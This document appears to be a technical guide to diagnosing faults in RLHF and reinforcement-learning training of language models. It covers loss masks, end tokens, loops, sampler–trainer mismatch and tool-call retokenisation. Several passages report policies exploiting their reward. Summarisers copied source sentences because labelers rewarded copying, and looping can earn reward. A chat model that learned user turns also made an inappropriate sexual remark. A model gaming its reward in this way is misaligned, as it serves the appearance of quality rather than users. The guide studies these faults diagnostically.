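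Cutting long prompts can also remove the cue for a reply. The summarisation prompts of Huang and colleagues end with "TL;DR:" and have a limit of 512 tokens. One of their examples has 519 tokens, so keeping only the first 512 would remove the cue, and the model would probably continue the post. Their code instead removes the post's last paragraph, which leaves 449 tokens with the cue intact. If only the longest prompts produce continuations, the cue has probably been cut off.

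### Models that learned to write user turns

In the forum post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data...*, Sam Marks says training on the whole transcript is by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research. A model trained this way learns to write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Marks says a friend made this mistake with a customer service model in 2021. During a demonstration for a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment, and the friend eventually worked out that a user had once said it to the model.

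The test for this mistake is to end a prompt with the marker that opens a user turn and let the model write the message. Someone who replied to Marks found the mistake with an interpretability tool, which showed that a model made strong predictions about the human before the human had said anything. The same person noted that sampling user turns would also have revealed this.

A pretrained model can also write a plausible user message, so this result alone is not enough. An engineer can compare the loss on held-out user messages before and after supervised training. A large drop suggests that the user turns were in the loss, but a small one might only reflect what the model learned from assistant replies, which often quote the user.

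It is uncertain how much damage this does in practice, and the available observations are all informal. Marks would be mildly surprised if it often caused strange behaviour in ordinary commercial models, and one commenter argues that training on related text can even help. Another reports that masking user and system text made it easier to teach a model new behaviour without harming its other abilities, and suspects that the mask matters most with long system prompts. The symptom can also go unnoticed, because a chat model usually writes a user turn only if generation continues past its own reply.

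### Prompt tokens in a policy-gradient loss

A supervised loss pushes up the probability of every token it includes, so leaving prompts in it teaches the model to imitate prompts. In a policy-gradient loss, the push depends on the advantages. For $G$ responses to the same prompt $x$, the prompt tokens contribute this gradient to the GRPO loss on the first step:

$$-\left(\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i\right)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

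Here $w_i$ is the weight of each token of sequence $i$ in the average. A supervised loss has a positive constant in place of the bracket. In GRPO, the bracket can be zero, positive or negative, as the earlier example of a 50-token prompt showed. Its sign can change from one prompt to the next, so the effects partly cancel over a run.

Even a consistently positive bracket only makes the prompt more likely where it already appears, before the assistant's turn. For this to cause repeated prompts in the samples, the policy would have to carry it over to its replies. A repeated prompt is therefore much weaker evidence of a mask fault in reinforcement learning than in supervised training.

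A better measure is the average log-probability of a fixed set of prompts, computed every few hundred steps. If supervised training includes the prompts in the loss, this average should rise steadily. During reinforcement learning, the mask is worth printing if the average rises or falls far more than it does in a run with a verified mask.

### Copying that earns reward

A policy can also repeat the prompt because the reward model gives copies higher scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Policies that started from the pretrained model mostly copied whole sentences, while those that started from a supervised model copied much less but made more mistakes.

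| Starting point for RL | Whole sentences copied (Reddit / news) | Summary opens with the source's first three words (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 71% / 98% | 28% / 78% | 26 / 29 |
| Supervised model | 6% / 30% | 8% / 17% | 11 / 20 |

The labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. A copied sentence is usually true, so copying was an easy way to avoid mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The labelers preferred the copying policy to human-written summaries in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. They preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences over the policy in 55% of Reddit comparisons and 60% of news comparisons.

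You can test whether the reward model encourages copying by using it to score a copy of the prompt, or of its first few sentences, and comparing that score with those of ordinary responses to the same prompt. If the copy scores at least as high, the reward gives the policy an incentive to copy, and changing the decoding code won't remove it. The KL penalty may not discourage copying much either, because the reference model also assigns high probability to the rest of a copied sentence once it has begun.

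Samples can help show whether a policy copies because copying was rewarded or the prompt was never removed from the output. On Reddit posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello", the copying policy reproduced the first three words 0.2% of the time. If the prompt had been left in the output, those words would have appeared every time.

Some copying is normal in a summary. One of the two sample responses in Hugging Face's PPO documentation copies 16 consecutive words from the post, and it has the higher score. The share of copied sentences in human-written summaries is a baseline for judging how much copying is too much.

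### Replies that never stop

Supervised training normally teaches a model when to generate the end token. It can't do so if the program also uses that token as padding and masks padding by token id, because the real end of the reply then drops out of the loss:

| | R1 | R2 | End | Padding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask with a separate padding token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask with the end token as padding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

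Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained with the second mask often writes without stopping. They use a dedicated padding token, and their models learn to end their summaries. A program can also keep the shared token if it builds the mask from positions and leaves the first end token after the reply unmasked.

Training doesn't teach a model when to stop if the loss mask excludes the end token of each reply. The loss barely shows this fault because only one token per reply is missing. Wen and colleagues found such a case in a framework's support for GLM-5.3-Flash, a newly released model, where the loss fell as usual.

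In the logs, the average response length climbs to the limit and a large share of responses are truncated, meaning they reach the limit without an end token. TRL's PPO program logs the number of end tokens as `val/num_eos_tokens`, but its documented metrics don't include the share of truncated responses. If a batch of 512 responses contains 480 end tokens and no response has more than one, 32 responses, or 6%, are truncated. This calculation doesn't work if the count includes padding that uses the same token.

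A high share of responses that reach the token limit can also mean that the limit is too low. In the preference data of Huang and colleagues, responses have up to 169 tokens, so a limit of 53 would cut off many that end properly. Doubling the limit for a few dozen prompts distinguishes the two cases. If most responses now end, the limit was too low, but if nearly all reach the new limit too, the policy isn't stopping.

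The next check is whether the raw output contains the end token. If it does and the text continues, the sampler isn't stopping at that token. The text after it is often unrelated to the prompt, because the model learned in pretraining that this token separates documents. Chat models may have one token for the end of a turn and another for the end of a document, and a sampler configured to stop at only one will continue past the other. Wen and colleagues also found a framework that exported three models without their generation configuration file. In Hugging Face's format, this file normally lists the end tokens, so a server may not stop at them if the file is missing.

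The settings passed to `generate` can be misleading. Huang and colleagues wanted generation to continue past the end token, as it does in OpenAI's 2019 code. They turned off the end token in those settings, but the model's own configuration restored it, so they had to change that configuration instead. Text after the end token may not be a fault in OpenAI's summarisation work either, because the program appears to have sampled a fixed number of tokens and then replaced everything after the end token with padding.

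If the raw output has no end token, you can check how likely the model is to produce one by placing a human-written reply after its prompt and reading the end token's probability at the next position. If this probability is already low in the starting checkpoint, the supervised stage didn't teach the model to stop. If it was high at the start and has fallen since, the RL run caused the problem, perhaps because the reward model scores longer answers higher.

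### Penalties for a missing end token

A reward model's score for an unfinished response may be meaningless. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model only on its output at the end token, and its outputs at other tokens were almost always negative. They therefore gave a fixed score of −1 to any response without an end token. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same fixed score to any summary without a newline between tokens 55 and 75.

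A fixed score for unfinished responses works only if finished responses usually score higher. OpenAI's rescaled scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so if they follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the starting model's responses score below −1. On a difficult prompt, all finished responses might score around −3, and a response that ran on until the limit would earn the highest reward. For the Reddit post at the start of this section, the supervised model's summary scored −3.42 and even the human-written one scored −1.66.

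TRL's `missing_eos_penalty` option subtracts a constant from the score instead of replacing it. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output is 0.24 at the last word token (a question mark) and 0.65 at the end token. If the end token were missing, a penalty of 1 would make the score 0.24 − 1 = −0.76 instead of 0.65. But this method still uses the reward model's output at a token where it never learned to produce a score, and another reward model might score unfinished text highly enough to outweigh the penalty. Plotting the scores of finished and truncated responses to the same prompts will show whether the penalty is large enough.

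Two other problems can make the penalty ineffective. If every response in a GRPO group is truncated and receives the same fixed score, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about stopping. If the RL completion mask leaves out the end token, finished responses get higher rewards, but the update never directly raises the probability of that token. In both cases, the share of truncated responses stays high despite the penalty.

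### Loops

A looping response repeats the same text until it reaches the length limit, so it also counts as truncated. The share of truncated responses that loop shows whether to look for the cause of the loops or for a missing end token.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. A phrase of $p$ tokens that repeats exactly meets this threshold after $30 + 19p$ tokens. A ten-token phrase must therefore repeat for 220 tokens, so the test would miss it in a 53-token summary. Testing short responses requires a shorter run and fewer repeats.

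Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is a common cause of looping. Pipis and colleagues tested released reasoning models on competition math problems, drawing 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. All the models looped at low temperature, and raising the temperature reduced looping. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

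Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause of looping, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would not loop more than the teacher. Their synthetic task shows how such an error produces a loop. In the training data, the right next step has a probability of 0.7 and going back to the start has 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time, while sampling at temperature 1 picks it only 30% of the time.

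RLHF programs usually sample rollouts at a temperature well above 0, while evaluation scripts often decode greedily. Loops that appear only in evaluation samples are therefore weak evidence that training has collapsed. Sampling the same prompts at the training temperature will show whether decoding is responsible. A higher temperature doesn't repair the model, however. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because their student models still wrote longer responses than the teacher at high temperatures.

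Once a loop begins, it tends to strengthen itself. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of pruned language models, fed a model the same sentence over and over and recorded the probability of each next token. The probabilities quickly levelled off at a high value, so the model was almost certain to continue the repetition. The middle of a loop therefore reveals little about its cause, and its start is more useful.

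Pipis and colleagues cut one response just before its final loop and let the teacher continue from there. The teacher did not loop, even with greedy decoding. An RLHF engineer can run the same test with the reference model. If the reference also loops under the same settings, the RL run probably didn't create the tendency. If it continues normally on most prompts, the RL updates made looping more likely.

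Broken generation inputs, such as the extra position indices that made generation collapse for Huang and colleagues, can cause loops at any temperature. These loops appear from the first step and may affect only prompts with padding. If the loop disappears when the model replies to a single prompt, without padding and with the library's default inputs, the fault is in how the program builds the batch.

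The reward can also favour repetition. One test is to repeat the last sentence of a normal response one, two and five times and score each version. If the score rises with the number of copies, the policy can earn more reward by looping. A second check is the average advantage of looping responses in a training batch. If it is positive, the current updates reinforce looping. The summarisation models trained by Ziegler and colleagues copied heavily from the source but repeated very little within a summary, which fits the instructions given to labelers to penalise redundancy but not copying.

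Researchers still disagree about why language models loop. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two possible causes, repetition in the training text and properties of the trained network, and argues that a fair comparison would need many independently pretrained models. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a study of text-recognition models, attributes repetition to an interaction between the training objective, the model's internal activations and the decoding method. The loop experiments described here examine models at inference and don't follow a policy into looping during RLHF, so they are better evidence for the decoding tests than for any claim about how often rewards cause loops.

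### Symptoms and deciding tests

The last column shows whether the cause is present before the first RL update. "Yes" means the starting checkpoint should also show the symptom when run with the same code and settings.

| Symptom | Candidate cause | Deciding test | Present before RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response begins with the exact prompt | program didn't cut off the prompt | compare the first token ids with the prompt's | yes |
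| Response continues the user's message | assistant marker or final cue missing | print the end of the prompt, add the marker or cue and resample | yes |
| Invented user message after the reply | supervised training on user turns | sample a user turn and compare the loss on user messages before and after supervised training | yes |
| Response copies selected sentences | copying earns reward | score a pure copy of the prompt | no, though the reward model already prefers copies |
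| Reply ends, then unrelated text follows | sampler ignores the end token | look for the end token in the raw output | yes |
| Reply continues without an end token | end token missing from the supervised loss | measure its probability after a human-written reply in the starting checkpoint | yes |
| Replies grow until they reach the limit | RL made the end token less likely | compare the same probability now and at the start | no |
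| Many replies stop just short of their natural end | length limit too short | double the limit | yes |
| Loops only in evaluation samples | greedy or low-temperature decoding | resample at the training temperature | usually |
| Loops from the first step, mainly in padded prompts | broken generation inputs | generate from one prompt without padding | yes |
| Loops become more common during training | repetition earns reward | score responses with a repeated last sentence | no, though the reward model already favours repetition |

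## When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A response can read normally and still be wrong to train on, because the trainer may give its tokens very different probabilities from the ones the sampler used to draw them. The two engines may do their arithmetic differently, the sampler may hold older weights, or the program may change the tokens before they reach the trainer. Nearly all the training experiments on this problem use programmatic rewards, mostly on mathematics. The disagreement arises before any reward is computed, so it can affect RLHF too, though errors have less room to build up in shorter responses.

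### One set of weights, two probabilities

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Programs usually keep running sums in 32 bits, which makes the rounding errors much smaller, but these errors still add up over a model's many layers.

The two engines add numbers in different orders because the sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel. They also use different kernels, the low-level GPU routines for operations such as attention. Even the same kernel can give different results for the same text, because the batch size affects how it divides up the sum.

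Lower precision widens the gap between the sampler and the trainer. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes roughly 70% of training time. To speed it up, some programs quantise the sampler, storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits while the trainer keeps 16.

Routing can widen the disagreement in mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and with it the input to every later layer. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the engines' logits. In a dense model, which has no experts, the differences were small and consistent with bf16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were equally small, but a few were very large, and these became more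 common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the problem in August, using vLLM as the sampler, FSDP as the trainer and a dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With identical weights, the sampler gave some tokens a probability of 1 while the trainer gave the same tokens 0. They first suspected vLLM. It didn't return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, which creates the same kind of gap as unreported top-k sampling, so they patched it to return them. Several training libraries, including verl, adopted their correction within weeks.

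### Separating mismatch from policy updates

The trainer's current probability for a token can differ from the sampler's because the engines disagree or because the weights have changed since the rollout. Yu and colleagues write the two effects as separate factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sampler}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t)}}_{\rho_t\ \text{(update)}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sampler}}(y_t)}}_{k_t\ \text{(mismatch)}}$$

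The update ratio $\rho_t$ changes with every gradient step, while the mismatch ratio $k_t$ stays fixed for the whole batch because it compares the engines at the same weights.

PPO's logged ratio depends on where the old log-probabilities come from. With recomputation, the trainer scores the sampled tokens again before the first update, so the logged ratio is $\rho_t$ alone, which starts at 1 however much the sampler and trainer disagree. With bypass, the program keeps the sampler's log-probabilities, so the logged ratio is $\rho_t k_t$, which can differ from 1 before any update. A program that recomputes therefore has to log $k_t$ separately to show the mismatch.

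### A sampler with no mismatch

A collapse may widen the gap between the engines, so a large gap during a collapse doesn't prove that the gap caused it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests directly whether the gap causes collapse, using a sampler called VeXact. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer and fixes the order of every sum regardless of batch size, so the two engines give bit-for-bit identical log-probabilities. The experiments train each model once with VeXact and once with vLLM.

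| Run | Training reward with vLLM | Training reward with VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts), one update per batch | falls from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | rises to 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO with recomputation | falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, near zero after step 1,665 | about 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO with bypass | falls to about 0.4 | about 0.93 |

Small numerical differences alone can therefore make a run collapse. The Qwen3-1.7B model is dense, so a collapse doesn't require expert routing. The GRPO result held for two more random seeds and for a small Llama model. This is strong evidence about the cause in these mathematics runs, but it doesn't show how many collapses elsewhere have the same cause.

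The average difference between the sampler and the trainer was small in every batch, but the largest difference was often close to 1 nat. In one example from Qwen3-8B, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that". The trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a blank line, at 56%, so it assigned "that" a probability of at most 44%.

Bypass puts the correct probability in the denominator, but the run still failed. The VeXact study attributes this to the gradient, which still comes from the trainer's version of the model, so an update can improve the trainer's probabilities without improving the sampler's. Over ten training steps with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because one update changes many token probabilities at once and normally moves a few in the wrong direction,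 even without a mismatch. The 17.3% may therefore not all be due to mismatch.

### One bad token in a sequence

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report by the Meituan LongCat Team on a model for text, images and audio, traces collapses to a few tokens in a sequence, or even one. Such a token can have a probability above 0.4 under the sampler but about 0.01 under the trainer, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the sequence differ by about 0.001 on average. Every later token is then conditioned on one that is very unlikely under the trainer.

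The team counted the responses in each batch that had at least one token whose probability differed by more than 0.4 between the two engines. This count rose along with entropy, gradient norm and the overall gap between the engines, and then the reward fell. The report has no run without mismatch for comparison, so its evidence that mismatch is the cause is weaker than VeXact's.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies a related pattern in GRPO runs that reuse old rollouts. Tokens with a negative advantage and a very low ratio were an early warning of collapse. Removing only these tokens from the loss didn't prevent the collapse, and the paper concludes that the tokens after them cause most of the damage. The low ratios came from policy updates rather than different engines, but in both cases a token with a tiny ratio has little weight in the update, while later tokens have ordinary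 ratios and keep their full weight.

### What appears in the logs

With bypass, the earliest sign is a ratio that differs from 1 on the first minibatch. verl-omni is a project related to verl that trains image-generating models, and its guide *Common Pitfalls* describes a mean first-step ratio of 0.99996. The model used flow matching, which turns noise into an image in many small steps and draws each intermediate image from a normal distribution. The scheduler, the code that takes these steps, computed each intermediate image's log-probability in 32 bits and then rounded the image to bf16 for storage, but the trainer scored the rounded image.

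On average, rounding errors push a point slightly away from the centre of its distribution, which probably explains why the mean was below 1 and all the clipping was on the lower side. Language model samples are stored exactly, as token ids, so the same result with a language model would need another explanation.

Storing the images in 32 bits brought the mean ratio to 1.0 with recomputation. But with bypass, the approximate KL fell only from about 0.000036 to 0.000033, and the clip fraction from 12% to 9%. Most of the gap therefore did not come from rounding in storage, and verl-omni attributes what remained to different attention kernels. A 9% clip fraction at such a small KL suggests a clip range far narrower than PPO's usual 0.2.

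The same guide describes a fault that looks much like rounding error in the logs. One engine set its position encoding from the number of real tokens and the other from the padded width, and this mismatch also raised the KL at the first step. An engineer should rule out such differences in inputs before attributing a high KL to rounding.

Later signs don't come in a fixed order:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. The gap between the engines and the validation accuracy both changed sharply at around step 300, so the gap gave little warning. The average response length had jumped from 1,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens at around step 100.
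- In the VeXact study's run with recomputation, the reward fell hundreds of steps before the gradient norm spiked. The KL between the current and old policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, because with recomputation it compares the trainer only with itself.

The mean and maximum of $|\log k_t|$ are worth logging in every run. The mean of $k_t$ is less useful because it is 1 by construction when the sampler reports its probabilities correctly.

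### Truncated weights and rejected sequences

The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's loss by $k_t$. If the sampler draws a token half as often as the trainer would, importance sampling doubles its loss. But a few tokens have very large $k_t$ and can dominate an update. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with $k_t$ above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the importance weights.

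Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed, caps the importance weight at a constant, often 2. Masking removes a token from the loss if its ratio is outside a chosen range. Sequence rejection drops a whole response if its total mismatch is too large.

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. With $p_t$ as the trainer's probability and $\varepsilon_t$ as the difference between the engines' log-odds, the ratio is exactly

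$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

A given $\varepsilon_t$ changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token and hardly at all for a likely one. In their measurements, the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ barely depended on confidence, so they cap $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ instead. This limits the weight to $1 + \lambda(1-p_t)$, with $\lambda = 2.3$. Three example tokens show the difference:

| Sampler | Trainer | $k_t$ | $\varepsilon_t$ | Weight with a cap of 2 | Weight with Yu's cap |
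|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.022 | −4.39 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.31 | 2 | 3.28 |
| 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 2.28 | 1.09 | 1.02 |

The first token is the kind LongCat-Next describes, and neither cap affects it because its ratio is small. Raising small weights would make things worse. When Yu and colleagues also set a lower limit of $(1+p_t)/2$, which would give this token 23 times as much weight, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 6.0%, below the untrained model's 28.9%.

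They trained on grade-school mathematics with three seeds and report these average accuracies over five mathematics tests:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before RL | 28.9% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 69.1% |
| Masking outside a range (IcePop) | 34.2% | 69.0% |
| Masking whole responses | 31.2% | 68.7% |
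| 16-bit FP16 numbers | 31.0% | 68.5% |
| Yu's cap | 34.8% | 69.9% |

Yu's cap has the highest average, but its lead over IcePop on the smaller model is about as large as the variation between seeds. The uncorrected runs also ended with higher average scores than the starting models, so this comparison is better evidence about accuracy than about preventing collapse.

### Do corrections only delay the collapse?

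*LongCat-Next* reports that truncated weights and a masked variant delayed the surge in entropy by only a few steps. The first token in the table of examples illustrates a possible reason. The trainer would choose it only once for every 45 times the sampler does, so its own weight is close to zero, but the tokens after it keep weights near 1. A full correction would reduce the weights of all the later tokens too.

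The LongCat team instead filters on the absolute difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the trainer assign to each token. It warns that some sequence-level methods miss a large mismatch on a single token because they average over the response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single ratio of 0.022 lowers the geometric mean of the ratios only from 1 to 0.996.

Zhang and colleagues partly agree. With most of the corrections they tried, training lasted longer but then collapsed more thoroughly than in the uncorrected run. Truncated token weights, however, prevented the collapse in their experiment.

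In the VeXact study, capping token weights and also rejecting responses with a large total mismatch worked better still, and training followed the zero-mismatch run closely. This is consistent with the LongCat team's warning about averages, because the rejection rule sums the mismatch over each response. The token with a ratio of 0.022 adds 3.8 nats to a k1 sum, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000.

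The claim that corrections only delay a collapse is therefore too broad. It fits several methods, but not truncated weights in Zhang and colleagues' run or the combination in the VeXact study. Capped token weights with rejection on the summed mismatch have the best support, though the direct comparison with VeXact used one small model. A run that stays stable throughout an experiment could still collapse later, and none of these methods rules that out.

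### Matching precision, routing and step size

A correction works on tokens the sampler has already drawn, whereas matching the engines reduces the gap itself. To reduce it, Qi and colleagues (2025) proposed FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits instead of bf16's eight. Other researchers disagree about how much it helps. The VeXact study cites it as useful for stability, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not prevent a collapse, and Yu and colleagues found that it added almost nothing in their comparison. Gu and colleagues report that keeping the trainer's main weights in FP16 made gradients become "not a number", which didn't happen with bf16.

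The model type may explain some of this. Better precision doesn't guarantee that both engines choose the same experts. Routing replay guarantees this by recording the sampler's choices and using them in the trainer, but Yu and colleagues don't include it in their comparison.

When the sampler is quantised, Gu and colleagues run the trainer's forward pass at the same low precision and keep the main weights in bf16. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the average mathematics score was 51.2, compared with 45.7 when only the sampler was quantised and 52.1 with bf16 throughout. Training was 1.3 times as fast as with bf16. They also saw long responses from quantised models drift into repetitive, garbled text, mostly in responses with a negative advantage. Generating from the same weights at 16 bits would show whether quantisation causes such text in a given run.

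Zhang and colleagues argue that precision is the wrong target. In their run, the gap grew with the gradient norm, and reducing the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the gap small for much longer. They recommend halving the learning rate repeatedly, on a schedule based on when response length surges. This schedule stabilised both models they tested.

Their measure of the gap sums log-probabilities over each response, so longer responses can raise it even if the gap per token is constant. Lowering the learning rate gives better evidence that the weights matter, but it also slowed every other change in the run, including the growth in response length.

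### Stale weights in the sampler

The sampler can also disagree with the trainer because it has older weights. This happens by design in asynchronous training, where the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates, and by accident when a weight transfer fails.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes by running one extra pass of the trainer with the sampler's weights. The gap between this pass and the sampler is numerical, and the gap between this pass and the current trainer is due to lag. With an 8-bit sampler, the numerical gap stayed near 0.02 nats per token for 40 steps. With a bf16 sampler that kept its starting weights, the numerical gap stayed below 0.001, but the lag gap grew a hundredfold.

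Li and colleagues found that the numerical part of the gap stayed constant, which seems to conflict with the growing gap that Zhang and colleagues observed. But Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps, and the gap in Zhang and colleagues' work widened at around step 300, so the two observations may both be right.

The two causes also need different corrections. The next table shows Qwen3-0.6B after 40 steps on an arithmetic game. Deviation is the KL to a model trained without mismatch, divided by the KL between two such models. The score centering correction subtracts the gradient's expected value under the sampler at each position.

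| Correction | Deviation, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Deviation, stale sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Capped weights and centering | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Training without mismatch reached 46.5%. Lag is harder to correct because a biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

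Li and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, the fraction of the batch that still contributes useful information:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[r_t^2\right]}$$

Here $r_t$ is the probability the trainer assigns to a token with its current weights, divided by the probability it assigns with the sampler's weights. If one token in ten has a ratio of 4 and the others have 2/3, the mean ratio is still 1 but the effective sample size is 0.5. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below 0.5 at step 11, just as the run with capped weights began to depart from normal training. By step 30, that run's deviation was 152. The sampler therefore receives fresh weights whenever the effective sample size drops below 0.5, which prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent.

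PPO's clipping limits lag only if the ratio compares the current policy with the sampler's weights. If the program recomputes the old log-probabilities with the trainer's latest weights before each batch, every ratio resets to 1 and clipping doesn't account for the accumulated lag. With a stale sampler, PPO with recomputed log-probabilities had a deviation of 699 and an accuracy of 0%.

When the sampler lags behind the trainer, the logged gap between them forms a sawtooth, because it grows after each weight transfer and drops back at the next. If transfers fail completely, the gap only grows, while the samples and their scores stay at the level of the starting model. The measured KL to the reference then turns negative, because the text comes from the reference while the policy moves away from it. In the Qwen3-1.7B run, where the sampler kept its starting weights, the measured KL would have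 been −0.15 nats per token at step 11, or about −8 nats for a 53-token response.

A direct test is to score one fixed text with both engines just before and just after a weight transfer. The gap between their scores should fall to its level at the start of the run. If it falls only part of the way, the transfer may be missing some of the weights.

### Text that is tokenised twice

An agent's program decodes the policy's output tokens into text to check for a tool call, runs any tool called and adds the result to the conversation. If the program then tokenises the whole conversation again, the resulting tokens may differ from the ones the policy produced.

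Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the example of a policy that writes "hello" as two tokens, "he" and "llo". The text is the same as the single token "hello", which is what the tokenizer normally produces:

| | Token ids in the loss | Stored log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy sampled | "he", "llo" | one for "he", one for "llo" |
| After decoding and tokenising again | "hello" | none that fits |

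If the response was bad, the update makes "hello" less likely, although the policy never sampled that token. Rewriting a tool call can also change its tokens by altering the spaces in its JSON, the order of its arguments or the capitalization of "false".

The symptoms depend on how the program handles the old log-probabilities. If it keeps the sampler's, the two rows have different lengths, and it may stop with a shape error. If padding hides the mismatch, every later token is compared with its neighbour's log-probability, which produces extreme ratios. If the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities on the new tokens, the ratio starts at exactly 1 and nothing looks wrong. Hugging Face mentions occasional unexplained loss spikes that start when a run moves from single replies to tool use.

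The fix is to pass token ids through unchanged. The program appends the sampled ids to one running list, uses the decoded text only to run the tool, and tokenises only the tool's result before appending it. It can build the completion mask at the same time. Decoding a response for a reward model with a different tokenizer is harmless, as long as only the score comes back.

Hugging Face gets the right tokens around a tool result by rendering a dummy conversation with and without the result and keeping the part that was added. This works only if adding a result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families it checked. The exception was Qwen3, whose template puts an empty reasoning block before the last tool call and removes it once a result follows. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

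Passing token ids through doesn't help when an agent deliberately rewrites its history, for example by replacing old turns with a summary, because the policy then continues a conversation it never sampled. Hugging Face treats everything up to the last rewrite as prompt, with a mask of 0, and trains only on what follows. In a long task with regular summaries, this may leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands.

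One can test an existing program by comparing the token ids that the sampler returned with those that reach the loss, for every response in a batch. They should be identical wherever the completion mask is 1. The batch should include multi-turn responses with tool calls, because single-turn responses may never pass through the code that tokenises text again.

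## Why averages look normal while samples get worse

Most curves in a training log are batch averages. An average can stay normal while a few responses turn to garbage, and sometimes while all of them get worse. The cause may be the averaging itself, a fault the metric shares with the loss, a normalisation step, or a difference between the scored text and the text that users read.

### A few bad responses in a large batch

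Suppose a batch has 512 responses whose reward-model scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Five responses then turn into garbage and score −6 instead of 1. The mean falls by 5 × 7 / 512, or 0.07. Random sampling moves the mean by about 0.04 from batch to batch, so the drop looks like noise. But the lowest score in the batch falls from about −2 to −6.

Bad tokens are even easier to miss. Twenty tokens that each contribute 10 nats to the KL raise the mean KL of a 50,000-token batch by only 0.004 nats per token.

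OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of dilution. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in more and more of their metaphors. The habit did not show up as a drop in an evaluation or a spike in a training metric. OpenAI measured it only after users complained about an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for the word.

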